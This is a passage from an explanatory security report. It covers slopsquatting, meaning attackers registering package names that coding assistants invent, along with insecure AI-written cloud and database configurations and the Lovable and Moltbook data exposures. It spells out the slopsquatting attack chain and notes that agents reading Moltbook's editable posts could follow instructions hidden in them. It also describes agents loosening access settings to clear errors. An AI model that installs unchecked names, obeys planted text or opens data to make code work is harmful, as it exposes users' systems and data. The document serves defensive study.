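3. A developer at the shop asks the same model, or a similar one, for help with a related task.
4. The answer includes one of the names.
5. The developer or a coding agent installs the package, and the registry sends the attacker's code.
6. That code runs on the developer's computer, where it may find passwords and access keys.

The attacker doesn't have to contact the developer or tamper with the model. Publishing on PyPI or npm is free, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload, so the main expense is querying the models. Churilov estimates that his study, which collected almost 200,000 answers, cost about $1,160.

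An older trick, typosquatting, relies on developers mistyping the name of a popular package. In *What is Slopsquatting?*, an article from the security company Aikido, Durnas explains that npm now refuses new names that are too similar to existing ones. This rule protects less against slopsquatting, because many of the names that assistants invent are not misspellings of real package names.

### Where the idea and the word came from

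Researchers suggested in 2021 that code-writing models might recommend malicious packages, though they rated the risk as low, according to Spracklen and colleagues. In early 2024, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security noticed that models kept telling people to install a Python package called `huggingface-cli`. The tool was real, but it came in a package called `huggingface_hub`. To test the risk, Lanyado published an empty package under the wrong name, and Durnas reports that it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months.

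The Chinese technology company Alibaba had copied the wrong command into the instructions for one of its public projects. Some of the 30,000 downloads probably came from people reading those instructions, so the total isn't a count of people who followed an assistant's advice.

Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) credit the word "slopsquatting" to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation, who combined "AI slop" with "typosquatting" in April 2025, and to Andrew Nesbitt, who popularised it (*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*). The two had been discussing registries' records of failed installations. Those records show which missing packages people try to install, so they would help an attacker as much as a defender.

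### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of invented package names. They took half their prompts from questions on Stack Overflow and had a model write the other half from descriptions of popular packages. Sixteen models produced 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. The researchers read any installation commands in the code and asked each model which packages the code needed. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from the package registries' lists.

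The three commercial models, all from OpenAI, invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and the open models invented 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.6%. Together, the models produced 205,474 different invented names. Spracklen and colleagues found rates of 5.8% for GPT-3.5 and 4.1% for GPT-4, much lower than the 24% and 22% in Lanyado's earlier tests.

The 2024 rates may be somewhat too low or too high. If attackers had already registered some invented names, the researchers would have counted those as real. But checking names only against the registry can inflate the rate by counting modules that come with Python, such as `math`, as invented. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* that this mistake raised the average Python rate of eight small models from 24.7% to 32.3%.

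An attacker cares most about whether a model will invent the same name again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times. The same name appeared all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never reappeared for 39%. An attacker could therefore find the names that recur reliably by repeating each prompt a few more times.

### Why the same names come back

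A model normally writes package names without checking the registry. It continues the text with whatever its training makes likely, and a name that follows the usual conventions can be likely even if nobody has ever published a package under it. Spracklen and colleagues tested whether invented names were unlucky random choices by restricting four models to their more probable options. The rate of invented names rose slightly. The wrong name is therefore often the model's most probable output, which explains why it recurs when someone asks again.

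Some of these names have recognisable origins. The npm name `react-codeshift`, for example, blends the names of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. About 9% of the invented Python names in the 2024 study matched real JavaScript packages. Some Python packages also have one name for installing and another for importing. Developers install `opencv-python` but write `import cv2`, and a model can confuse the two.

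Simple spelling mistakes explain few of the names. Only 13% were within two characters of a real Python package's name, and nearly half differed by six or more. Less than 0.2% belonged to packages that had since disappeared.

Sometimes the developer supplies the wrong name, perhaps because they only half-remember it. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) asked 17 open models for help with things that don't exist. The models caught 86% of misspelled package names but went along with 94% of correctly spelled fictional ones. Larger models did better on fictional packages and features overall, failing 61% of the time compared with 88% for the smallest. But the largest, with 671 billion parameters, went along with all 22 requests for nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages.

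### Five newer models

In April 2026, Churilov gave the 2024 study's prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. The fourth version of his paper, from November 2026, corrects the earlier ones and gives these rates.

| Model | Invented, of all packages mentioned | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
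| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

All five models' rates fall between that of the best model of 2024 and that year's commercial average, so the leading models had barely improved in two years. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the group, has caught up with the commercial ones. Every model now has a higher rate for Python than for JavaScript, a reversal from 2024.

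GPT-5.4-mini ranks last in the first column and first in the final one, mainly because it refused or gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, and an answer without code can't name a package.

The comparison with 2024 is not exact. Churilov took the names from installation commands and import statements and did not ask the models which packages they needed. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, and if the newer models saw them in training, their true error rates could be higher than measured. The models also answered without tools, whereas a coding agent may be able to search the registry before it chooses a name.

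The rate of invented names also depends heavily on the kind of request. Across the five models, invented names made up 2.3% to 3.1% of package mentions in answers to Stack Overflow questions, and 4.8% to 5.4% in answers to prompts based on package descriptions. Hillah and colleagues gave six models 189 realistic Python tasks and found almost no invented packages once they allowed for the two-name problem. They conclude that slopsquatting is more of a danger in unusual requests than in everyday ones.

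Small models, which people can run on their own computers, still do much worse. Djire and colleagues tested eight models with up to 8 billion parameters across four programming languages, and between 16% and 48% of the packages the models recommended did not exist.

### Why Churilov's first figures were too high

The first three versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. About a fifth of the apparent inventions turned out to be counting errors. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the count fell from 1,394 to 1,098:

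- 189 were correct import statements for real packages whose installation name is different, as with `cv2`.
- 51 referred to packages that already existed when the model named them. Churilov had compared the names with an old list that did not include them.
- 44 were names that no registry would accept, so nobody could have registered them.
- The remaining 12 were unclear cases or variant spellings.

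For the new version, Churilov looked up every name in the live registries, using two methods on each of two days in November 2026. If a package existed, he compared its creation date with the date of the model's answer. An older package meant the model had been right, while a newer one meant the model had invented the name and someone had registered it afterwards.

### Names that all five models invent

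In 2024, 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models, which suggested that an attacker would have to target users of a particular model. Churilov found 104 names that all five of his models invented, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. He had reported 127 before the corrections.

These names make up less than 5% of the 2,282 different names in the study but account for 42% of the times that a model mentioned an invented package (2,699 of 6,363). Most invented names are rare and come from only one model, while the common ones tend to be shared. An attacker who registered a shared name could reach people who use assistants from several companies.

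Churilov suggests two reasons for the overlap. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, including tutorials that call a package by an informal name. Models also extend naming patterns too far. For example, parts of the Ember web framework have names like `@ember/service` that look like separate packages, but Ember supplies them all together. If these explanations are right, one company can't remove the shared names by retraining its own model.

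An outsider could register only some of the 104 names. Four of the JavaScript names use a prefix that belongs to the Ember organisation. Staff at Socket, a security company, judged the other 12 JavaScript names to be available. PyPI's security team told Churilov that 41 of the Python names on his original list were available, but he doesn't know which ones, or how many of them are on the corrected list.

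### How many invented names people register

Churilov told PyPI and Socket about the shared names on April 29, 2026. The next day, he accidentally published the list in his own public repository, where it stayed until November 7. He used the mistake to test whether attackers were watching for such lists. If they were, they should have registered the published names more often than similar unpublished ones.

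He found no sign that they did. By November 7, people had registered 1 of the 104 shared names and 24 of the other 2,178, about 1% of each group. In the main comparison, which matched names by length and by how often the models used them, people had registered 0 of 87 published names and 2 of 101 unpublished ones. The statistical margin rules out an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points.

This is only weak evidence that publishing such lists is safe. Few people may have seen this one, since the archived copy had only 20 downloads. Churilov also calculates that groups of this size could reliably reveal only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%.

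Only one of the 25 registered packages is known to have contained malware, and npm removed it. Two others were empty, and the publisher of one said it was there to reserve the name. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Some could be malicious, and some could be ordinary projects whose developers happened to choose the same name.

Churilov also found that at least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously hosted malware. Thirteen were on npm, which had replaced the malware with placeholders, and ten were on PyPI, which had removed the packages. The attackers may have chosen these names for reasons unrelated to AI, such as their resemblance to the names of popular packages. The models' suggestions would still have sent people to the malware while it was online.

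### A rough estimate of the risk

Multiplying the lowest rate of invention by the share of names that people registered gives a sense of scale:

3.63% of mentions × 1.1% of names ≈ 0.04%, or about 4 in every 10,000 mentions.

This is the chance that a package mentioned by Claude Haiku 4.5 is one it made up and someone has since registered. The estimate assumes that people register common and rare made-up names at the same rate, that the prompts resemble real requests, and that the developer asks after about six months of registrations. With the rate for GPT-5.4-mini, the chance is between 5 and 6 in 10,000.

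The chance of getting malware is probably lower. Only one of the 2,282 names had confirmed malware, and using that count instead gives about 1.6 in 100,000. A mention does no harm unless someone installs the package. But the 22 packages that Churilov did not inspect could raise the estimate, which also leaves out names that attackers had registered before the model suggested them.

The figure depends on what attackers have done so far, and they could do much more. By Churilov's counts, the 104 shared names made up roughly 1.9% of the five models' package mentions. An attacker who controlled all of those names would control the packages in about 190 of every 10,000 mentions, nearly 50 times the estimate above. The registries' rules block some of the names, so the actual maximum is lower, but registering a few well-chosen ones could still raise the risk considerably.

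### Demonstrations, accidents and attacks

A confirmed case of slopsquatting would need a package name that an assistant invented, malware published under that name, and a victim who installed it because of an assistant. Each reported case lacks evidence for at least one of these.

| Case | Did a model invent the name? | What was in the package? | Did assistants lead people to install it? |
|---|---|---|---|
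| `huggingface-cli`, 2024 | Yes | Nothing | Probably, along with copied instructions |
| `react-codeshift`, January 2026 | Almost certainly | Nothing harmful | Probably, a few times a day |
| `unused-imports` | Possibly | Malware | Unknown |
| Flood of npm packages, August 2026 | No evidence | Malware | Unknown |
| One npm name in Churilov's study | Yes | Malware | Unknown |

Lanyado's package was a demonstration, and others have followed. In July 2026, SecurityWeek reported on tests of similar mistakes outside package registries. AI tools invented names in up to 85% of cases when researchers asked them to fetch popular code repositories, and in up to 100% when asked to install "skills", which are files of instructions that an agent can download to learn a task. *Skills That Don't Exist* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in the public registries where developers find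 skills.

*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (Eriksen, 2026) traced the name `react-codeshift` to an October 2025 change that added 47 AI-written skills to a public project. At least two of the skills mistakenly told agents to run `react-codeshift`, a package that did not exist. Other developers copied the project, and the name spread to 237 repositories, including one with a Japanese translation.

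Eriksen, who works for Aikido, registered the name in January 2026 before any attacker did, and published a harmless placeholder. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal because automatic scanners fetch every new package. Downloads of an unused package then usually stop, but this one kept getting one to four a day. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the skills, which is plausible, although download counts don't show who or what made the request. The number of copies makes the problem look bigger than it was, since nearly all were direct copies of one project and none belonged to a major project.

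The package `unused-imports` did contain malware, and npm has since blocked it. Its name is a shortened form of `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`, a real tool that finds unnecessary lines in code. Durnas says it may have been a slopsquatting attack, but that Aikido can't prove what the attacker intended. In early February 2026 it still had 233 downloads a week, which could have come from assistants, old documentation or projects that already included it. A person could easily shorten the name in the same way, so the name isn't specific evidence that a model made the mistake.

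The largest attack linked to slopsquatting has the weakest connection to it. In August 2026, someone published hundreds of malicious packages on npm within about two days. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* calls them slopsquatting in its title, but its text says the names may be randomly generated. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) counted 846 affected components, and Socket's *Flooding Dropper* (2026) lists 789 different packages.

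Sonatype found that many of the names combined set terms, such as "bigops" and "bnpl" (buy now, pay later), with other words. A simple program could produce such names without a language model, and none of the three companies reports that an assistant suggested them. The packages also had unusually high version numbers, starting at 35, which would fit dependency confusion, an attack in which someone publishes a package under a name that a company uses internally. The company's tools may then install the public copy because its version number is higher. None of the three companies suggests this explanation, but the evidence fits it at least as well as it fits slopsquatting.

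### Why looking up the name is not enough

Checking that a package exists before installing it does not protect developers from an attacker who registers a name the assistant made up. The check passes once the attacker has published a package under that name, and before then the installation would fail anyway.

Looking up a package name is still useful when someone first writes it down. A lookup would have kept `react-codeshift` out of the original skills, where it remained for months before somebody claimed it.

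Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tried to measure how much a PyPI lookup misses. They built a detector for suspicious Python packages and ran it on answers from two open Llama models. It flagged 179 suggestions. About half did not exist on PyPI, so a lookup would have caught them. The other half existed, and the detector flagged them because of details such as their number of maintainers.

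In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) checked four of the names from that paper and found a package for each on PyPI. For example, a model asked for a tool to extract tables from PDF files may suggest `tabula` when the right package is `tabula-py`. The `tabula` package draws tables using text characters and has had no release since 2012.

As that example shows, a registered package with the wrong name can be harmless. Raj and Sahu call many of the existing packages squats or low-quality lookalikes, but they did not establish that any contained malware. Their result shows that checking whether a package exists misses many wrong suggestions, but it doesn't show that half of the wrong suggestions are attacks.

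### Checking a package's age and reputation

Hillah and colleagues use a stricter check, based on a package's age, its number of releases and whether the author has filled in a name and a summary. They had six models answer 100 prompts about obscure or fictional libraries. The check raised ten warnings that a lookup would have missed, all caused by two packages.

Nobody has shown that either package is malicious, and both may be new projects by honest developers. The system gave each warning about a 30% probability of being right. It can find packages that deserve a closer look, but the test included no known attacks, so its success rate against them is unknown.

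Two of the ten features in Raj and Sahu's detector, the number of maintainers and whether the package links to a GitHub page, provide 82% of its predictive power. A handwritten rule based on those two worked as well as the trained system. An attacker who knew the rule could probably satisfy it by adding a link and a second maintainer account. A package's age is harder to fake, but an attacker can register a name early and wait.

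Popularity alone is a poor guide to whether a package is legitimate. Durnas points out that malicious packages also get regular downloads, and recommends checking whether the publisher and registration date are what you would expect for the real project.

### Allowing only approved packages

A company can go further and permit only packages on an approved list. An attacker's new package would not be on the list, however plausible its name. An allowlist is therefore the strongest of these defences in principle, provided that someone reviews each addition. Spracklen and colleagues agree that a list of known good packages would work better than a lookup, but call it a blunt method that needs constant updating. They did not test one, so there is no measurement of how many attacks it would stop or how often it would hinder developers.

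A list can also restrict which package names a model generates, and *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a method for doing this that aims to eliminate invented names. If the list contains everything on PyPI, an attacker can get a package onto it just by publishing one, which isn't possible with a short, reviewed list.

### Making models invent fewer names

Other defences try to prevent wrong suggestions. Spracklen and colleagues tested three of them on two open models. The table shows the share of suggested packages that did not exist.

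| Defence | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Adding relevant real packages to the prompt | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Having the model check its own suggestions | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Further training on answers with only real packages | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three together | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Training worked best, but it also made the models worse at programming, much worse in DeepSeek's case. The share of problems that DeepSeek solved on a standard programming test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, while CodeLlama's fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. Later work, such as *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026), looks at other ways to change models.

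Djire and colleagues found that adding real packages to the prompt reduced the average hallucination rate of their eight small models from 29.7% to 18.1%, the largest improvement of the seven defences they tried. It helped on average with Python, Ruby and Rust, but with JavaScript it made seven of the eight models worse and raised the average rate across all eight by 12.7 percentage points. The researchers suspect a problem with how their system searched npm.

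Djire and colleagues also warn that a model can lower its rate just by recommending fewer packages, including fewer useful ones. An improvement in any such test may therefore come partly from making fewer recommendations, rather than from better distinguishing real packages from invented ones.

Training that relies on the registry to tell real packages from invented ones has the same weakness as a lookup. If an attacker registered an invented name early, the training program would label it as correct, and the model would learn to suggest it with more confidence. This would probably happen rarely at present, since in Churilov's data people registered only about 1% of invented names in six months.

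### Agents that check packages themselves

Coding agents can look up a package, read its page and try another if the installation fails. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting* reports that Claude Code, Codex and a version of Cursor with extra checking tools invented fewer package names but still invented some. An agent that reacts only to failed installations is no safer once an attacker has registered the invented name, because the installation then succeeds.

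An agent can also find a wrong package name in official documentation. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* described research on files that companies put on their websites to guide AI tools. On 120 websites, these files pointed to names that nobody had claimed. An agent that checked the documentation before installing such a package would have found the same wrong name.

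A second model helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the first. Raj and Sahu's system first used a small Llama model and passed its failures to a larger one from the same family, which gave an acceptable answer in only 14 of 85 cases. They recommend using a second model from a different company, but did not test this. It would probably help with the many names that only one model invents. However, Churilov's 104 shared names would get past any pairing of the five models he tested if the second model repeated the first one's suggestion.

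## How secure are the configurations that assistants write?

An assistant's configuration almost never passes a full security scan unless the request spells out the settings. People's configurations often fail the same scans, but in a comparison from August 2026, models' files drew about three and a half times as many warnings per item configured as people's files. Missing access rules have also exposed real people's data in applications built with assistants, although the assistants were only part of the cause.

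### Why insecure settings are easy to create

An insecure setting takes effect as soon as a tool applies it, whereas a flaw in code does nothing until someone sends the input that triggers it. Exploiting the setting may also take no skill, since anyone who finds a database that accepts requests from everyone can read it.

Permissive settings also tend to make a system work sooner. A closed database returns nothing until the developer has written a rule for each kind of user, and every missing rule shows up as a broken page. An open database works on the first try. So a developer, or a coding agent that keeps making changes until the errors stop, quickly notices when access is too tight but gets no signal when it is too loose.

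Many of these flaws are also omissions. Reviewers can spot a dangerous line if they know what it looks like, but a file that lacks a protective line will look normal to them.

### One table, open and restricted

Suppose the online shop keeps its orders in Supabase, a database hosting service popular with people who build applications with AI. The customer's browser sends requests straight to the database, using a key that anyone can find in the web page's code. That key only identifies the project and isn't meant to be secret, so the database needs its own rules about who may see which rows, which Supabase calls row-level security.

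```sql
-- Open: create the table and stop there
create table public.orders (
  id int primary key,
  user_id uuid not null,
  item text not null
);

-- Restricted: create the same table, then add
alter table public.orders enable row level security;

create policy "users can read their own rows"
on public.orders for select to authenticated
using (auth.uid() = user_id);
```

Under the defaults that Supabase used until 2026, the open form lets anyone with the project's address read, add, change and delete orders, according to Supabase's *RLS Disabled in Public*. The shop's website still looks right because it requests only Maria's orders when she logs in. But Maria or a stranger can edit that request to ask for every row.

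In the restricted form, the `alter table` line turns the protection on. The public key then gives access to nothing until the developer writes policies, according to Supabase's *Row Level Security*. The policy here follows Supabase's sample and lets logged-in customers read the rows that carry their user ID. The shop would need further policies to let anyone add or cancel an order with the public key.

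A developer who adds only the `alter table` line will find Maria's order page empty. An assistant asked to fix the page might write the policy above, or one whose condition is just `true`. Both make the page work, but the second lets every logged-in customer see everyone's orders.

### A Terraform benchmark with two scanners

*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) tested how often seven models write secure settings for Amazon's cloud. The models were given 17 tasks involving file storage, encryption keys and private networks, each in three versions. The first version did not mention security, the second added general advice to encrypt data and block public access, and the third listed the exact rules that security scanners would check, with the settings each rule required. Each model attempted every version five times with a sample configuration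 and five times without one, for a total of 510 attempts per model.

They checked that each file was valid Terraform, then ran two free scanners, Checkov and Trivy. The table shows how many of the three commercial models' files passed.

| Model | Trivy: no mention of security | Trivy: general advice | Trivy: exact rules | Checkov: no mention | Checkov: general advice | Checkov: exact rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
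| Claude Opus 4 | 4 | 105 | 124 of 134 | 0 | 4 | 31 of 134 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 78 | 84 of 106 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 51 | 24 of 146 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 146 |

Claude Opus 4's best results were 92.5% with Trivy and 23.1% with Checkov. Each figure is the share of valid Terraform files that passed every check, so a file that broke a single rule counted as a failure. The researchers' settings show that the model they ran was actually Claude Opus 4.5.

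General security advice made the largest difference with Trivy, so leaving security out of the request matters for configurations as it does for code. More detail didn't always help. GPT-5.4 passed Trivy 51 times with general advice but only 24 times when given the exact rules. Vargas and colleagues attribute the drop to more elaborate designs, whose parts depended on each other in ways Trivy could not resolve.

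The other four models were small, open and mostly old. Even with the exact rules, only 8 of their 227 files passed Trivy and 1 passed Checkov. The largest of them, WizardCoder, wrote valid Terraform in 78% of its attempts, but none of them passed Checkov.

### How two scanners can disagree so widely

When the prompt included the exact rules, 93 of Claude Opus 4's 134 valid files passed Trivy and failed Checkov. No model wrote a file that passed Checkov and failed Trivy, so Checkov was the harder test here.

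Vargas and colleagues set a stricter pass mark for Checkov than for Trivy. They counted only Trivy findings of medium severity or higher, but any Checkov finding failed a file. Checkov rates severity only with a paid subscription, so they could not have applied the same filter to its free version.

The other is what the rules cover. The Checkov rule that files broke most often requires storage to send a notification when its contents change, and the second most often broken requires a copy of the data in another region. Both can be good practice, but neither prevents unauthorized access. A small business might reasonably decide not to pay for a second copy, and its storage would then fail Checkov even if it were private and encrypted.

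So the 23.1% may understate how many files were safe, and the 92.5% may overstate it, especially as the prompt had listed Trivy's rules in advance. Seven of Claude Opus 4's ten Trivy failures came from two network tasks, in which models tended to leave out traffic logs and limits on the default firewall group.

### What human-written templates change

The Terraform benchmark had no human comparison. *Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) added one by running three scanners (Checkov, Trivy and KICS) on files written by models and by people. Nine models, some in several reasoning modes, wrote 1,196 files for 100 tasks. The human-written files were 634 templates from three public collections.

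Shaw counted warnings per resource, where a resource is an item the file creates, such as a server or a storage bucket. Small files have far more warnings per resource than large ones, so Shaw compared only files of similar size. Among the human templates, the average was 4.5 in files with one resource and 1.1 in files with twenty or more.

On that basis, every model's configurations had between 3.2 and 3.9 times as many warnings per resource as those written by people. The gap was widest in files with one resource, where the models' configurations had 4.9 times as many, and was not statistically significant in files with twenty or more. Turning on a model's built-in reasoning reduced warnings by about 13% on simple tasks, but telling it to think step by step made no measurable difference.

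The human baseline helps interpret studies that test only models. None of Claude Opus 4's files passed Checkov when the prompt didn't mention security. But the median human template in Shaw's collection had one warning per resource, so at least half of those templates would also have failed a test that allows no warnings. Shaw's comparison still suggests that assistants do worse than people.

The size of the gap is less certain, partly because of what the prompts asked for. Of the 100 tasks, 52 requested something insecure, such as a server with an open port for remote logins, and a model that follows such a request gets a warning. The first version of the paper said that the prompts described only functions, but Lokesh Chauhan, an outside researcher, checked the published data and found otherwise. With the insecure requests excluded, the models still had 2.4 to 4.2 times as many warnings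 as people, depending on the model and on whether Shaw or Chauhan classified the prompts. Only 10 to 15 tasks asked for neither secure nor insecure settings, which is too few to show what models do by default.

Shaw's program also failed to count many resources in Kubernetes and CloudFormation files, which together make up a fifth of the models' files. Undercounting inflates the number of warnings per resource and can put a large file in the group of small ones. This could account for part of the overall gap and some of the especially wide gap in one-resource files.

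The warning count is most reliable for Terraform, where models averaged 4.6 warnings per resource, about 1.7 times the average of 2.75 for people. The gap would probably be wider between files of equal size, because the models' Terraform files were about ten times as large and large files usually have fewer warnings per resource.

Finally, the people and the models had different tasks. Many of the human templates are teaching examples, which may be simpler or tidier than the ones companies use. Shaw doesn't claim to know which way this biases the result.

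### A second human comparison

Ansible is a tool that installs and sets up software on servers. In *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code*, Konala, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to write an Ansible file that installs the web server Tomcat. Their request did not mention security. They compared the results with 119 human-written files for Tomcat.

The published scores average about 0.60 for the models and about 0.64 for the people, on a security scale from 0 to 1. The difference is in the same direction as in Shaw's result, but it is small, and each model wrote only one file. None of the models used Ansible's encrypted store for passwords, so they left sensitive data readable in the file.

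The researchers then put a long list of requirements in the prompt, including security controls from the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that publishes checklists for common software. Twelve of the 16 models failed to produce valid code that met the requirements. The best model, Claude Opus 4, satisfied 20 of the 21 controls for Tomcat and all 7 for the database MongoDB. The best human-written files satisfied 5 of the Tomcat controls and 3 of the MongoDB controls.

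Konala and colleagues present this as a fourfold improvement over people, but the comparison was unequal because the model was given the list of controls, while the people had published general-purpose files that they may never have meant to satisfy it. The experiment does show that some models can follow a detailed security specification when a developer supplies one. Xu and colleagues found much the same for ordinary code.

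Developers may also ask an assistant for something insecure. In *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026) wrote 89 such requests, based on mistakes in real projects. A developer might, for example, ask the assistant to protect passwords with SHA1, an outdated method. Only 7% of the files from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were secure. When the researchers also asked for secure code in the prompt, the share rose to 17% for GPT-4o and 8% for Gemini.

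However, the models did object more often when given the extra instruction. The share of answers that contained a weakness and no warning about it fell from 75% to 44% for GPT-4o and from 56% to 34% for Gemini. Both models are now old, and the study measures whether an assistant pushes back against a bad request, not what it does when left to choose.

### Kubernetes files and build workflows

Kubernetes runs programs in containers, which package a program with everything it needs. Its manifests set what each container may do. There is little evidence on AI-written manifests. Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025), in *IaC Generation with LLMs*, cite a study in which more than 35% of the manifests written by ChatGPT had configuration smells, which are signs of poor practice but not necessarily security flaws.

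That rate may not be unusual. *GENSIAC* (Li, Grella and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies of human-written configuration scripts. One found security weaknesses in 10% to 40% of the scripts, and the other in 18% to 33%. Those studies covered other tools and used other definitions, so they give only a rough idea of what is normal. People make security mistakes in Kubernetes too. *Towards Secure Cloud-Native Computing* (2026) mentions an analysis of 2,039 manifests that found eleven types of mistake. Assistants also write container files, the instructions for building containers, but none of the benchmarks above covered these files.

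Build workflows are files of instructions that a service such as GitHub Actions follows to test and publish a project whenever its code changes. GitHub issues a temporary key to the project for each run, and a `permissions` block in the file can limit what the key can do. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found no such block in 71.2% of workflows. Without the block, the key gets the project's default rights, which can include permission to change most things in the project, according to *Granite* (2025).

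Excessive permissions matter because workflows run other people's code. In March 2025, for example, attackers compromised `tj-actions/changed-files`, a ready-made step that developers add to their workflows. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) lists excessive permissions among ten common weaknesses and shows an example from the automation tool n8n.

The 71.2% figure covers workflows in general, so it doesn't measure how often assistants fail. But assistants tend to repeat patterns that are common in public code, so they probably often leave the block out too.

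### Lovable: missing access rules in 170 projects

The service Lovable builds websites from plain-language descriptions, and many of these sites store their data with Supabase. On March 20, 2025, Matt Palmer examined Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turned LinkedIn profiles into web pages. He edited a request his browser sent and got the whole table of users, including about 500 email addresses. Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable, and told Lovable so in his first report.

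In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) describes a script that he and his colleague Kody Low ran on 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase. The script opened each project's home page, recorded the page's requests to outside services and tried to change them into requests for all the data. This worked at 303 addresses belonging to 170 projects (10.3% of the projects tested). The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to paid services.

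The true share could have been higher, because the script checked only home pages and never logged in. It could also have been lower, because some tables, such as a list of blog posts, are meant to be public, and Palmer doesn't say whether the script excluded them.

On April 14, an engineer at the software company Palantir also found the problem and showed publicly that he could extract home addresses and the amounts people owed. Ten days later Lovable released a security scan. Palmer says it checked only whether a table had any access policy, not whether the policy was right, so a policy whose condition is `true` would have passed.

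In late May, Palmer tested Linkable again. The site now restricted logged-in users, but he could get around this by removing the login information from a request. He could also add a record marked as paid without paying.

*CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists the CVE record as disputed. Lovable maintains that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. The record covers every affected site, so a count of CVEs would show one flaw where Palmer found 170 exposed projects.

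### Moltbook: an open database behind a social network

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that became popular within days in January 2026. Its founder wrote on X, "I didn't write a single line of code for @moltbook", and said that AI had built it from his technical plan.

On January 31, researchers at the security company Wiz looked around the site as ordinary visitors. Within minutes they found its Supabase key in the page's code, where such keys normally are. The database behind it had no row-level security, so the key let anyone read and change everything. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* lists what was open:

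- login keys for 1.5 million agents, with which an attacker could have posted as any of them
- about 35,000 email addresses
- 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained keys to OpenAI accounts
- every public post, which anyone could edit.

The ability to edit posts was arguably the worst part, because thousands of agents read them and might have followed instructions an attacker hid there. Wiz does not report that anyone misused the database. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, independently found the same problem.

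Moltbook closed the hole in just over three hours, but needed four rounds of fixes. The first protected only three tables. After the second, Wiz could still edit posts, and after the third, it found more tables open to anyone, including one with almost 30,000 email addresses. Someone who sets access rules table by table can easily miss one.

### Was it the assistant, the platform or the user?

In both cases the immediate fault was a missing or inadequate access rule, and the assistant is the most likely source. Lovable's tool generated the sites that Palmer examined, and Moltbook's founder says he wrote no code. But neither report includes the prompts or the commands that created the tables, so they don't rule out that an owner switched the protection off. Wiz traces the Moltbook exposure to a single Supabase setting and argues that assistants should turn on row-level security by default.

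According to Supabase's 2025 documentation, *Securing your API*, row-level security was on by default for tables created in the dashboard but off for tables created with SQL. Assistants usually write SQL, so the tables they created were unprotected unless they added a line to enable it.

The users accepted the result without checking it, and Moltbook's founder launched a public service that way. Lovable's customers are harder to blame, because a service that promises to do the programming attracts people who can't check the database themselves. Palmer suspected that many of them did not understand row-level security. Lovable was better placed to prevent the problem, since one change to its tool could have protected every new site.

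Supabase has since changed its defaults. Supabase (2026) acknowledged in January that row-level security can be complex for developers new to it. In April, Supabase (2026) announced that browsers and other outside programs would not be able to access new tables until the developer explicitly granted access. This default began rolling out gradually to new projects on May 30, and Supabase planned to extend it to existing projects on October 30.

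With this default, an assistant that omits the access rules produces a page that doesn't work, instead of a database that anyone can read. The protection may not last long, because the error message for a missing grant contains the exact command that adds it. If a coding agent runs that command to clear the error but doesn't turn on row-level security, the table could be as open as before.

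## Which safeguards reduce the flaws, and by how much?

Every safeguard tested so far leaves some flaws in place. In recent experiments, a paragraph of security instructions cut scanner warnings in new web applications by about a third. Showing one model why its repair had failed raised its success rate from 46% to 92%. Feedback from real attacks also works well but takes more effort to set up. Many of these gains are reductions in warnings, and a change can remove a warning without fixing the flaw.

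### Security instructions in the prompt

A developer can state security requirements before the assistant writes anything. This takes almost no effort and addresses one known cause of flaws, which is requests that don't mention security.

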